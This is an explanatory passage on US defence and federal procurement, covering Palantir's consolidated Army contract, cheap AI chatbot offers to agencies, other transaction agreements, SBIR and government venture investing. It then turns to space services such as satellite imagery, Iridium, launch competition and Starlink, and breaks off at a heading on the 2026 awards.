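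The $10 billion value reported in headlines is a ceiling. The Army must pay only a guaranteed minimum, which Danielle Moyer of the Army Contracting Command declined to disclose in Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025). Beyond that, it can buy as much or as little as it likes. Moyer said that if a better deal or a competitor came along, "we can come off it without any repercussions". She also compared the agreement to an à la carte menu, with the Army paying only for the items it wanted. Spending the full $10 billion would mean about $1 billion a year, compared with roughly $100 million a year for the Vantage extension.

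The savings are plausible, and fewer resellers should make the spending easier to trace, but the agreement reduces competition. When Palantir worked under another contractor, that contractor could in principle have replaced it at the next renewal, and a new project was at least a chance to consider other firms. Under a single contract with Palantir, the Army can place an order without inviting other offers. The agreement came four months after the Army abruptly cancelled plans for a separate $10 billion software procurement, as Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) noted. Moyer said in 2025 that the Army was negotiating 10 to 15 similar agreements for software it had bought repeatedly, so this way of buying will probably spread to other suppliers.

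Moyer has a legal right to walk away, but its usefulness depends on whether the Army could move its data and users to an alternative in time. Economists call this difficulty of switching lock-in.

Procedures meant to bring in newcomers can also favour established contractors. Under a "commercial solutions opening", an agency describes a problem in general terms and invites firms to propose products, with simplified paperwork. Palantir won $27 million this way in fiscal 2025, 40 percent of all unclassified spending through the procedure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). The sums are small, so one or two awards could change that share.

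### Artificial intelligence for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys common goods and services for federal agencies, uses the government's size to bargain in much the same way. Under its OneGov programme, launched in April 2025, it negotiates directly with software makers on behalf of all agencies. That summer the makers of AI models began offering prices unrelated to their costs. OpenAI offered executive-branch agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for $1 per agency. Anthropic also asked for $1, Google for 47 cents and Elon Musk's xAI for 42 cents. Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for up to twelve months to agencies that already paid for its top licence.

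An earlier Microsoft offer suggests how such a price can lead to later sales. In 2021, after Russian hackers had broken into several federal agencies, the company gave the government free security upgrades for a limited time and helped install them. Former employees later told ProPublica that the company expected agencies to keep the upgrades and start paying, because removing them would be costly and disruptive. Microsoft said it was responding to an urgent request from the administration to improve security.

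The OneGov offers should be easier to leave. Several rivals made similar offers within weeks, so an agency could try more than one, and a clerk who uses one chatbot to answer questions can switch to another the next day. Reliance becomes more likely once an agency connects a model to its records, trains staff on it and builds its own tools around it. If the supplier then raises the price steeply, officials cannot normally demand certified cost data, because the product is commercial. The low first price does no harm if agencies compare suppliers again when it expires. A sign of reliance would be agencies renewing at many times the original price without inviting other offers.

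### When an agency may skip competition

Congress allows a sole-source award in seven situations. Three matter most for software: only one responsible firm can meet the need, the need is so urgent that delay would seriously harm the government, or an open competition would reveal national security secrets. The others cover preserving a vital supplier or research capability, international agreements, purchases that another law authorises, and cases where the head of the agency finds that competition would be against the public interest. Poor planning does not justify a sole-source award. The contracting officer must write a justification, larger awards need approval from more senior officials, and the agency normally has to publish the justification.

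One rule particularly helps established suppliers. For follow-on work on specialised equipment, an agency may treat the existing supplier as the only source if switching would cause unacceptable delay or duplicate costs that the government is unlikely to recover through competition. The more the government has invested in one firm's system, the easier it is to justify buying from that firm again without competition.

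On 4 August 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg addressed a one-page memo, with the subject line "Funding Palantir", to the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its comptroller, who manages the budget. He directed them to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services until the end of March 2027, and to work with the armed services to find money to continue from April 2027 to the end of 2028. He justified the funding by saying that Palantir's work was helping the department and its prime contractors understand delays in making and maintaining munitions and the vehicles that deliver them. According to *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (Vincent, 2026), he did not identify the products or the accounts that would pay for them. Vincent, who saw the memo, describes it as issued, but *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through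 2027* (Jamison, 2026) calls it a draft.

Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) pointed out that Feinberg named no contract and cited none of the grounds for a sole-source award. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition*, objected that Feinberg started with the supplier, when an agency normally writes down what it needs and then finds one.

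An unnamed Pentagon official told Vincent that the memo was a "planning directive" and "standard practice", and that the department routinely issued similar ones for many industry partners. The official linked it to a programme that brings business executives into Pentagon buying, and declined to name another company that had been the subject of one.

The missing justification does not make the memo unlawful, because a justification belongs in the contract file and a deputy secretary who sets aside money has not yet signed a contract. The Pentagon may not need a new award. Its other agencies can already order Palantir's commercial products under the Army's enterprise agreement, and those orders would not normally need their own justification. But this weakens the Army's assurance that the agreement's $10 billion ceiling commits nobody to spend. Once such a contract exists, a one-page memo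 from a senior official can be enough to turn a good part of the ceiling into orders.

Palantir has received $3.2 billion in federal obligations since 2024, about half of it without competition, according to Defense One. That is close to the share for the Pentagon's contract money as a whole, so these figures do not show special treatment. An anonymous official's claim that such memos are routine is harder to accept. The department could support it by releasing a comparable memo about another company, and could answer the critics by naming the contract that the $243.9 million will go through. Without that name, nobody outside the government can tell whether the Pentagon needs a legal ground, or which one it is relying on.

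## Agreements outside the normal rules, and public venture money

The preference for commercial items helps firms that already have something to sell. When the Pentagon wants a product that does not exist yet, or wants to test a civilian one in the field, it can use an "other transaction" agreement, or OTA. The FAR does not apply to these agreements, so officials and the firm negotiate the terms, including who owns the results, when the government pays and who may inspect the firm's accounts.

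Congress created other transaction agreements (OTAs) for NASA in 1958, the year after Sputnik. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), Congress gave DARPA temporary power in 1989 to use OTAs for research. Congress later made the power permanent, extended it to the whole Pentagon, and widened it to cover prototypes and then production.

### From prototype to production

The main rules are in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, which defines a prototype broadly enough to include a working model, a new military use of a commercial product, or a business process. In September 2026, for example, the Pentagon used a $100 million OTA to test a way of sharing services with a venture studio, a company that founds and funds start-ups. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract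 model*, reported that vendors earn money under the agreement only from the costs they eliminate.

Officials may use an OTA for a prototype only if it meets one of four conditions:

1. At least one nontraditional defence contractor or non-profit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
2. All the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
3. Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
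4. The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

A large weapons maker can meet the first condition by bringing in a start-up. The Pentagon's guide to OTAs counts participation as significant if, for example, the newcomer supplies an important new technology.

Larger prototype agreements need more senior approval under the law as Congress amended it in December 2024. The head of the buying office must approve those worth more than $100 million. Above $500 million, the senior procurement executive must find that the agreement is essential to critical national security objectives, and Congress's defence committees must receive 30 days' notice.

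The most valuable part of the law for a supplier lets an agency give it the production work without another competition. The agency must have chosen the firm competitively for the prototype, and the prototype must have succeeded. The original call for proposals need not have mentioned production. The production award can be another OTA or a standard contract.

Suppose the Army wants software that warns mechanics when a truck engine is about to fail. It pays a start-up $12 million to try the software on 300 trucks, and then $180 million to install and run it across the fleet.

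| Step | Under an OTA | Under a standard FAR contract |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the firm | The Army describes the problem, reads short papers from 20 firms, hears three pitches and picks the start-up. | The Army publishes its requirements and criteria. A losing bidder can protest to GAO. |
| Prototype, $12 million | The two sides negotiate each term, and the start-up keeps its source code. | Standard clauses cover data rights, audits and termination. |
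| Production, $180 million | The Army awards the work directly to the start-up. | The Army holds a second competition or justifies a sole-source award. |
| Checking the price | The Army gets whatever cost information it has negotiated. | Without competition, the firm must certify its cost data unless an exemption applies. |

The Army held a competition only for the $12 million prototype, but that competition also determined who would receive $192 million. Because the production award exceeds $100 million, a senior official must find in writing that it is essential to critical national security objectives and notify Congress at the time. A rival would have little chance of stopping the award, since GAO generally considers only whether an agency was entitled to use an OTA.

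Outside scrutiny is also limited. An agreement worth more than $5 million must normally let GAO examine the firm's records, but the law exempts a firm that has not signed any other agreement giving the government audit rights in the previous year. A start-up new to government work would therefore be exempt on its first agreement.

### Consortia

The Pentagon often awards OTAs through a consortium, a group of firms, universities and non-profits that work on a particular kind of technology. A management organisation, usually a non-profit, runs the group for a fee. It recruits members, researches the market, sends members the government's requests for proposals, and passes the money to those whose projects the government selects.

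A consortium gives officials a ready list of suppliers and spares small firms from searching for opportunities across the whole department. The Space Enterprise Consortium, for example, had 629 members, 534 of them nontraditional contractors. But the main federal contract database has often listed the consortium's manager as the supplier instead of the firm that did the work. This is a large gap, because managers received half of all the money for prototype OTAs between fiscal 2021 and 2024.

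Records have improved since 2022, when the government added fields for the names of the firms doing the work. GAO checked 2,431 records from fiscal 2023 and 2024 for known consortium managers and found that 84 percent named the right firms, while the rest still listed the manager. In some agreements each new project is a change to one original award, and the database copies the old details into every change. Contracting officials usually know who is doing the work, but Congress cannot see it in the database.

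### What GAO found

For its 2025 study, GAO analysed four years of contract records and compared them with the Pentagon's reports to Congress. It also examined 18 weapon programmes that had used prototype OTAs. Twelve were Army programmes for missiles, air defence and artillery, and six were space programmes. GAO chose the programmes from areas that used OTAs heavily, so the results do not describe OTAs in general.

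Obligations under these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. The total was already close to $17 billion in 2021, when the Army committed $3.4 billion to develop a Covid-19 vaccine, but it fell to about $12 billion the following year. Prototypes accounted for 90 percent of the $62.9 billion that the Pentagon committed in this way from 2021 to 2024.

The fiscal 2024 total for OTAs is less than 4 percent of the $521 billion the Pentagon committed to unclassified contracts a year later. Julia Gledhill, a critic of Pentagon spending, is therefore wrong to call them the predominant approach to military contracting in *The Pentagon Has Gone Too Far In Using Other Transaction Authority (OTA)* (2026), though she has good reason to point to their growth. OTAs matter because the Pentagon uses them early, when it is choosing suppliers for programmes that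 may last for decades.

Ten recipients received $35.9 billion, or 57 percent of the four-year total. That share does not show that the market had few suppliers, because four of the ten were consortium managers, which received $24.5 billion and passed most of it on. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, L3Harris and Raytheon received $8.2 billion directly, while Microsoft and the drug company AstraZeneca received $3.2 billion. Established contractors probably received more as consortium members, but the figures do not show how much.

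The Pentagon also has poor data on what its prototypes lead to. It knew that it had committed $2 billion to production OTAs in fiscal 2024, but it had no reliable count of prototypes that had moved into production under standard contracts. Its report to Congress for fiscal 2023 listed 48 such contracts. GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts and that most of the rest were OTAs. Officials attributed the errors to a field missing from the form they had sent out, and the Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to set up a proper tracking system.

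Of the 18 weapon programmes, ten had switched or planned to switch to standard contracts before production. Two planned to use the shortcut from prototype to production, two to rely on prototype agreements alone, and four had no settled route, including a howitzer programme that the Army had cancelled. Officials who chose standard contracts wanted more information about costs and stronger legal protection. One official who had signed a production OTA thought the government would have got a better deal under the FAR, because the firm would have had to disclose more of its costs.

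Termination rights were another concern. Under a FAR contract, the government can end the work when it chooses, but the contractor generally cannot. Officials told GAO that some OTAs let either party withdraw. That may be reasonable for an experiment, but it is a serious risk once troops rely on the product.

### Speed and new entrants

Supporters say OTAs are quicker and attract firms that would otherwise avoid the Pentagon. Officials on most of the ten programmes that moved to standard contracts agreed with at least part of this. One said proposals arrived one to two months after a call for an OTA, compared with three to six months for a FAR contract. Another said hearing proposals in person saved more than three months.

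The measured times vary too much to show whether OTAs are faster. The programmes GAO studied took between one and 16 months to award their OTAs, and the Pentagon's own guide lists it as a myth that OTAs are always faster, because negotiating every term takes time. Returning to the FAR can also use up some of the time saved, and on one programme it added as much as three months to the schedule. Gledhill points out that the Pentagon does not track whether production OTAs deliver equipment sooner than ordinary contracts, and signing earlier helps much less if the equipment still arrives late.

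About 94 percent of OTA money from 2021 to 2024 went to agreements that reported significant participation by nontraditional contractors. But a single subcontractor can be enough for an agreement to qualify, and the Pentagon does not know how much of the $59 billion involved reached such firms. In most of GAO's 18 programmes the lead contractor was an established company such as Raytheon or Lockheed Martin. Nontraditional contractors led two and mostly worked as subcontractors on the others, supplying things like specialised optics for lasers. Officials described that contribution as critical, but the newcomers were often working for the companies that already dominated the business.

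Bowne's research among artificial-intelligence companies helps explain what might attract more of them. He invited 370 American firms with products of possible military use to take part. Of these, 111 completed the survey, and he interviewed people from 15. About 23 percent of the companies had never carried out a Pentagon contract.

Three-quarters of the respondents had a positive or very positive opinion of the Pentagon as a customer. Only 4.5 percent agreed at all that it was simple to compete for its contracts and carry them out, while 87 percent disagreed. Discussing the customer's problem before signing a contract was very or extremely important to 96 percent, and over 80 percent said the same of a quick award and of the ability to negotiate intellectual property rights. An OTA can offer all of these, though a slow or inflexible official can undermine any of them.

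The survey gives weaker evidence on whether firms prefer OTAs to FAR contracts. When Bowne asked whether companies would choose a FAR contract over an OTA, 39 percent disagreed, 14 percent agreed and 47 percent gave a neutral answer. He left the question out of his analysis because many respondents had too little experience to compare the two. His caution was justified, because perhaps 16 or more of the 34 firms that described themselves as traditional contractors had misunderstood their own status. About 84 percent of the sample counted as small businesses, whose contracts are exempt from the full cost-accounting rules.

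### Microsoft's headset

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System, the Army goggles that Poulson valued at $5 billion, is the hardest case for supporters of OTAs to defend. Microsoft adapted its commercial augmented-reality headset to show soldiers maps, sensor images and targets. Although it is one of the world's largest companies, Microsoft counted as a nontraditional contractor because the legal definition does not consider size.

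The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production OTA for a headset, worth up to $21.9 billion, without a second competition. Hardware and software problems delayed the headset, and the Army cut back the programme and the value of the award. By April 2025 it had committed about $1.4 billion, 6 percent of the original maximum. It planned to reopen the work to competition and to pay for the design and prototype of a new version through another OTA.

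The Army was never obliged to spend up to the ceiling and stopped well short of it, but it still lost a substantial sum on a product that needed replacing. The law made that mistake easier. Production without competition depends on a "successfully completed" prototype, but the Pentagon decides what counts as success, and officials who have spent years on a project have little reason to judge it a failure. A second competition would have made the Army compare Microsoft's headset with alternatives before planning such a large purchase.

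A standard contract might not have saved Microsoft's headset project, since plenty of programmes have failed under the FAR. The Army also began a howitzer under an OTA and cancelled it after its gun barrel and turret could not withstand repeated firing, a failure GAO attributes to immature technology. Other production OTAs cover modest purchases with little technical risk, such as $49.4 million for a commercial rifle sight. Officials told GAO that commercial products were better candidates for production OTAs than complex new weapons. Microsoft's headset started as a commercial product but needed so much adaptation that it carried the risks of a new weapon.

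### From option to default

The Trump administration has made other transaction agreements (OTAs) a preferred way to buy. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth told the armed services to use them by default for programmes on the Pentagon's fast track for software, and in April an executive order extended the preference to defence purchasing more widely. The preference for OTAs in software fits what officials told GAO, which is that OTAs suit software better than large weapons. But officials also told GAO that OTAs lack the standard protections and so need experienced negotiators, and that the Pentagon might not have enough of them if demand grew and its workforce shrank. One part of the department had already turned down requests for production OTAs for this reason.

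Congress then removed many of the same cost rules from standard contracts. The defence authorization act that became law on 18 December 2025 exempts nontraditional contractors from certifying their cost data when they sell to the Pentagon, from federal rules on which costs the government will reimburse, and from requirements for their accounting and purchasing systems. McCarter & English's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026) notes that the exemption took effect at once, without new regulation. The start-up in the truck example would no longer have to certify its costs under a FAR contract, but a traditional missile maker still would. The choice between an OTA and a standard contract therefore now matters less for newcomers than for the large primes.

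The exemption covers most of the industry. A company qualifies if it has gone one year without a contract under the full cost-accounting rules. Researchers at George Mason University estimated in 2025 that only 7.5 percent of the defence industrial base could not qualify, according to Federal News Network's *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025). The estimate appears to count firms rather than dollars, and the excluded group includes companies that receive a large share of the money. The act then shrank that group further by raising the value at which a contract comes under the full rules from $50 million to $100 million.

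For companies still classed as traditional, the act raised the threshold for certified cost data from $2.5 million to $10 million. The change applies to defence contracts signed after 30 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). A senior buying official can still waive the exemption for a nontraditional firm, but must notify Congress. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring and Haynes Boone expect such waivers to be rare.

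Haynes Boone's *Warfighting Procurement Authorization* (2025) welcomes the changes but finds it unclear how, without the old rules, auditors will decide which costs are reasonable on contracts that repay a firm's actual costs. The rules existed because a firm with several customers can charge shared expenses to whichever one checks least. Gledhill fears that contractors will now do this, and wants Congress to limit OTAs to research and development. The risk she describes is greatest where the government repays costs, because a firm selling at a fixed price gains nothing by moving its expenses around after the price is agreed. Her proposal would also end the route from a successful prototype to production, which is much of an OTA's appeal to a company with investors.

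### The Defense Innovation Unit and small-business awards

The Pentagon opened the Defense Innovation Unit in Silicon Valley in 2015 to find commercial technology for the armed forces. The unit seeks proposals through a commercial solutions opening and uses an OTA for the prototype. Companies can respond with a short paper or slides, and the unit invites the most promising firms to pitch. It then negotiates with the firm it chooses. If the prototype works, another part of the Pentagon can move straight to production.

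Since December 2023 the law has named the unit's director among the officials who can use OTAs. The director can also make the written finding that an OTA is essential, even for a prototype worth more than $500 million, though Congress must still receive 30 days' notice. This removes a layer of approval, but the head of an office meant to promote commercial technology now also judges whether OTAs are essential for its largest projects.

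The December 2025 act extended commercial solutions openings, previously limited to innovative products, to all commercial products. It also widened the Pentagon's power to award follow-on production after such an opening without a new competition. Officials must still justify a sole-source award, a step that the production rule for OTAs does not require.

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) is an older way for the government to reach small companies. Federal agencies with large research budgets must spend a set share of that money on small firms. A company first wins a modest award to test an idea, and can then compete for a larger one to develop it. Agencies can later buy the result with other money and without another competition, so under SBIR, too, an early competition can determine who gets the later work.

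In a conventional SBIR competition, the Pentagon specifies the technology it wants, sometimes in great detail. From 2018 the Air Force also ran "open" competitions, in which firms could propose any product they thought the service could use. The economists Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong compared the two types. They used evaluators' scores to compare firms that had narrowly won an award with firms that had narrowly missed one. Such firms should be much alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award.

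Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to attract venture capital, obtain patents and win Pentagon contracts outside the SBIR programme. Winning a conventional competition had no clear effect on any of these, but made another SBIR award more likely. This is better evidence than a survey, because it tracks what happened to firms rather than what their managers said they wanted. Rathje had worked on the Air Force's reform and so had an interest in its success, though the method limited how much that could affect the result. The study cannot show whether the products were useful to the Air Force, and its findings apply most directly to firms that narrowly won or lost.

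Legal authority for SBIR lapsed in autumn 2025, and Congress restored it in April 2026. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–83* (2026) requires agencies to check whether an applicant poses a security risk "for any reason". An agency can refuse a firm that has ties to companies on federal blacklists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, or that poses any other risk the agency considers serious enough. The agency can decide how much to tell the firm about its reasons, and the firm can apply again. Congress added this check on newcomers while it was removing others, and it will affect small firms with foreign investors most.

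### The government as investor

The CIA set up In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment fund, in 1999 to buy small stakes in start-ups. SBIR awards, by contrast, do not give the government a share in the company. In-Q-Tel works for the intelligence agencies but is legally separate from them, and it often pays start-ups to adapt their products for intelligence work. Its early investments included Palantir and Keyhole, a mapping company that Google bought and whose software became Google Earth.

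This approach has advantages over an ordinary purchase. The agencies learn about a technology while it is still easy to influence, and a young company gains a demanding customer and shows other investors that its product may be useful to the government. But In-Q-Tel's money is usually a small part of what a company raises, and once the company has grown, the fund has little power over its prices, its other customers or the conditions it sets on use. Public investment can help create a supplier that the agencies later find hard to replace.

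The Pentagon has also begun taking ownership stakes in private companies. The December 2025 act gave it new powers to strengthen parts of the industry through contracts, grants, OTAs and investments made through third parties. It can use these powers only with money that Congress sets aside for them, and they expire at the end of 2035. In June 2026 a Senate defence panel proposed an oversight board, regular briefings and limits on direct investments, according to Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*.

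When the Pentagon owns part of a firm competing for a contract, it has a conflict of interest that ordinary purchasing does not create, because its decision will affect the value of its own shares. Officials may still choose the better product, but a losing firm will have reason to doubt that they did, and under an OTA it will have few ways to find out.

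## Satellites: from owning systems to buying a service

In space, the Pentagon has often gone beyond buying finished commercial products and bought services instead. When the government owns a satellite system, it pays a contractor to build the satellites to a government design, and its staff or hired operators run them under its direction. When it buys a service, a company owns the satellites or rockets, and the government pays for images, phone calls, data capacity or launches.

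The choice affects who controls tasking (deciding what a satellite does next, and for whom), pricing and upgrades.

| | Government owns the system | Government buys the output |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | Officials decide | The company decides, unless the contract gives the government priority |
| Price | The government pays the whole cost, however little it uses the system | The two sides negotiate, and other customers may share the cost |
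| Upgrades | The government specifies them and pays | The company decides, with its whole market in mind |
| When the contract ends | The satellites remain | Access stops |

Many contracts fall between owning a system and buying a service. A customer can pay for priority, or pay part of the cost of a new satellite in return for features it wants. Upgrades are the hardest to buy this way. Berglund (2026), in *Aligning Defense Products to National Security Space Needs*, points out that companies with a large and varied commercial market give military customers little say over how the companies' technology develops.

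### Buying pictures of Afghanistan

The United States has had its own spy satellites since about 1960. Ikonos, which the American company Space Imaging launched in 1999, was the first commercial satellite that could show objects about a metre across.

When the bombing of Afghanistan began on 7 October 2001, the Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency bought exclusive rights to all the images Ikonos collected over the region. Aviation Week's *Shutter Control* gave the price as $1,912,500 a month. The pictures cost another $20 per square kilometre, according to *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA. At that rate, one complete picture of Afghanistan would have cost about $13 million. The agreement was renewable monthly, and in November the two sides extended it into January 2002.

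The military's own satellites were thought to take far better pictures than commercial ones. Lumpkin (2001), in *Military buys exclusive rights to commercial satellite's pictures of war zone*, suggested that the military made the purchase to get an extra view of the country and to stop others from seeing the satellite's pictures. The agency's commercial imagery manager, Thomas Hennig, told AFCEA that the agency also wanted the pictures because they were unclassified and could be shared with allies and aid organisations. Planners also turned them into three-dimensional simulations in which pilots could rehearse low flights through the mountains. Hennig conceded that the pictures were often not accurate enough for the most demanding precision strikes.

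Under a 1992 law and a 1994 presidential directive, the government could already order licensed companies to stop collecting or releasing images, a power known as shutter control. In *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*, a report for Congress, Rowberg (2002) expected a court challenge if the government used this power, because the order would block publication in advance. Buying the rights avoided that challenge and kept Space Imaging in business. UPI (2001) called the arrangement "checkbook shutter control", and it frustrated news organisations that relied on the company's cheap pictures.

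A customer with enough money could therefore control a satellite it did not own, at least for a few months. But the agreement covered only one company, and on 18 October, less than two weeks after the agreement took effect, its rival DigitalGlobe launched a satellite that could take sharper images.

### How the government kept the imagery firms in business

At that time the imagery companies needed the government more than it needed them. Rowberg found that no owner of a commercial imaging satellite was making a profit, and aircraft still had about 90 percent of the market. The companies had counted on large federal purchases, but the mapping agency said it could not afford as many pictures as it wanted.

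In 2003 the agency began signing long-term contracts. Space Imaging announced a five-year agreement, ClearView, with a ceiling of $500 million and a guaranteed minimum of $120 million over the first three years. DigitalGlobe received a similar one. The guaranteed minimum mattered more than the ceiling to a company trying to raise money for its next satellite, because investors could rely on it.

The next programme, NextView, also helped pay for new satellites. The agency, by then renamed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, chose DigitalGlobe and a smaller firm, Orbimage. Space Imaging lost out, and in 2006 Orbimage bought it and took the name GeoEye. In 2010 the agency offered DigitalGlobe and GeoEye up to $7.3 billion in total over ten years. Budget cuts two years later fell mostly on GeoEye, which merged with DigitalGlobe in 2013. The agency had paid to keep two competitors in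 business, but its cuts left it with a single American supplier of the sharpest commercial pictures.

DigitalGlobe became part of Maxar in 2017. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites and had taken over the purchasing of imagery, divided the work again. It gave contracts to Maxar (up to $3.2 billion over ten years), BlackSky (up to $1 billion) and Planet. Maxar's imagery business now trades as Vantor. The companies owned the satellites throughout this period, but their survival depended largely on government spending.

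### Iridium and rented bandwidth

An early Pentagon deal for telephone service saved another failing company's satellites. Motorola had spent $5.5 billion on Iridium, a network for calls from handsets anywhere on Earth. It opened in November 1998, charged up to $5 a minute and went bankrupt the following August with about 60,000 customers. New investors bought the system for $6.5 million, according to FlightGlobal, and in December 2000 the Pentagon agreed to pay them $3 million a month for unlimited calls by 20,000 government users.

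According to the Department of Defense's *U.S. military buys airtime on Iridium satellite system* (2000), the Pentagon had no handheld service like Iridium's. Iridium worked at the poles and in places the Pentagon's own satellites did not cover, which suited special forces and search-and-rescue teams. The Navy alone needed more than twice the capacity then available.

Officials also described the deal as a bargain. Gilmore (2000), in *DoD Gets Global With Satellite-Phone System*, reported that the Pentagon would pay 10 to 30 cents a minute, while commercial customers would pay about 80. But the monthly fee came to $150 for each of the 20,000 users, so each would have had to talk for 500 minutes a month to bring the price down to 30 cents, and for 1,500 minutes to reach 10 cents. Before the bankruptcy the Pentagon had used only about 800 Iridium phones, so the real price per minute may well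 have been above the commercial one at first. The fee also kept the network running, however. Iridium says the Pentagon signed a seven-year airtime contract worth $738.5 million in 2019. That is about $105 million a year, nearly three times the original rate, for many more users.

Iridium was built for voice calls. Forces in Afghanistan and Iraq also needed capacity for drone video, maps and email, and the Pentagon's own satellites could not carry it all. The Pentagon leased the rest from commercial operators, mainly through the Defense Information Systems Agency, which bought through intermediaries. In 2001 the Army found satellite capacity for Afghanistan at $34,700 a month, when the agency's price was $139,000, according to Route Fifty's *Defense overpays for satellite time, GAO says* (2003). Nearly a fifth of the Pentagon's reported bandwidth spending in fiscal 2002 bypassed the agency.

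The Army saved money, but units that bought separately risked ending up with equipment that could not communicate with other units'. The Pentagon also did not know how much it was spending in total, which made it hard to judge whether renting was cheaper than owning. Twelve years later, GAO's *Defense Satellite Communications* found that the Pentagon still did not know its total spending and that resistance to central purchasing continued.

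### The launch monopoly and SpaceX's lawsuit

Private companies had always built the Pentagon's rockets, but the number competing and the way the government paid them changed. In the late 1990s the Pentagon backed two new rocket families, Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V, expecting commercial customers to share the cost, but few came. In December 2006 the two companies combined their government launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), which the competition authorities had approved. Although both rockets now came from one seller, the Pentagon supported the merger because keeping two meant that a fault in one would not ground every military satellite.

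ULA was very reliable and very expensive. On top of the price of each rocket, the Air Force paid it to keep its workforce and launch pads ready, a payment that Senator John McCain put at $800 million a year. In December 2013 the Air Force placed a bulk order with ULA for 36 rocket cores (a core is the main body of a rocket) without competition.

SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, sued in the Court of Federal Claims in April 2014 for the right to bid, arguing that its Falcon 9 could carry many of these satellites for much less. The Air Force replied that the bulk order saved billions, and that Falcon 9 had not yet passed certification, the series of flights and engineering reviews it required before trusting a rocket with satellites that could cost more than $1 billion each. The lawsuit also drew attention to the Atlas V's Russian engine. Russia had just annexed Crimea, and the judge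 briefly barred the government from paying for more engines, until federal departments told the court that the purchases did not breach sanctions.

The court never decided whether the bulk order was lawful. In January 2015 SpaceX dropped the case, and the Air Force agreed to open more launches to competition. It certified Falcon 9 that May. In April 2016 SpaceX won the first competition, to launch a GPS satellite, in which ULA did not bid. SpaceX's price was $82.7 million, which the Air Force said was about 40 percent below ULA's.

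SpaceX's share has grown since. In 2020 the Air Force assigned 60 percent of the next five years' launches to ULA and 40 percent to SpaceX. In April 2025 the Space Force, which had taken over military launch, planned to give SpaceX 28 missions worth $5.9 billion, ULA 19 worth $5.4 billion, and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin seven worth $2.4 billion. The average is about $212 million a mission for SpaceX, $282 million for ULA and $341 million for Blue Origin, although the missions differ in weight and orbit. In July 2026 SpaceX won another $1.6 billion for 18 Falcon 9 launches, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Secures $1.6 Billion To Launch Space-Based Sensing Sats* (2026), or about $89 million each.

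### Why reusable rockets and low orbits mattered

A Falcon 9 has two stages. The much larger first stage lifts the rocket through the thick part of the atmosphere and separates after a few minutes. Most rockets drop this stage into the sea, but the Falcon 9's first stage fires its engines again to slow down and lands upright, so SpaceX can prepare it for another flight. The second stage carries the satellites into orbit, and SpaceX does not recover it.

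Suppose a first stage costs $30 million to build and $1 million to prepare for each further flight. Flying it ten times instead of once cuts its cost per launch from $30 million to about $4 million. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, reports that it has reflown one first stage 34 times. Reuse also raises the number of launches, because the factory no longer has to build a new first stage for each one.

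Reuse explains only part of the fall in cost. The prospectus cites a NASA estimate that Falcon 9 cut the cost of reaching orbit from an average of $18,500 per kilogram to about $2,700. That estimate is for the 2010 version, five years before SpaceX first landed a booster, so the early savings came from building the rocket more cheaply. Reuse lowered SpaceX's own costs further, but customers benefit only if competition or hard bargaining makes the company lower its prices.

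Cheap launches made a different kind of communications network affordable. Traditional communications satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, where they match the Earth's rotation and so stay above the same spot. Three can cover most of the planet, but a request and its reply take about half a second to travel that far, and everyone in a very large area has to share each satellite's capacity. A satellite a few hundred kilometres up cuts the delay to a small fraction of that. It also serves a smaller area, so the network can reuse the same radio frequencies elsewhere and carry far more traffic in total. But each satellite passes out of view within minutes, so another must always be ready to take over, and a fast internet service needs thousands of them.

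Iridium had already tried low orbit, with 73 interlinked satellites, but its cost ruined its first owners. SpaceX could launch its satellites on its own reused rockets. By the end of March 2026, it had about 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit, roughly three-quarters of all working satellites that could manoeuvre.

### What Starlink and Starshield are

Starlink is SpaceX's commercial satellite internet service. The customer's flat antenna tracks the satellites electronically. The satellite overhead passes the data to a ground station with an ordinary internet connection or, by laser, to another satellite. The lasers are particularly useful to armed forces because they let a ship in mid-ocean or a unit in hostile territory connect even if the nearest ground station is thousands of kilometres away. Losing a few satellites does little harm, since traffic can take another route.

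Starlink had about 10.3 million subscribers by March 2026. Ukraine's armed forces came to rely on it after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, although SpaceX has limited where they could use it.

Starshield is the version for government and military users. SpaceX describes it as a separate, secure network that draws on its experience with Starlink. The satellites can also track targets, carry out reconnaissance and give early warning of missile launches, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). Some customers buy a service that runs over the commercial satellites on government terms, while others pay for satellites of their own, so the name covers both sides of the table at the start of this section.

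The Space Force buys the service through a contract open to many suppliers. Iridium (2023) announced in September 2023 that it had won a place on the contract for five years, with an option for five more. That month SpaceX received an order for Starshield worth up to $70 million.

### The 2026 awards

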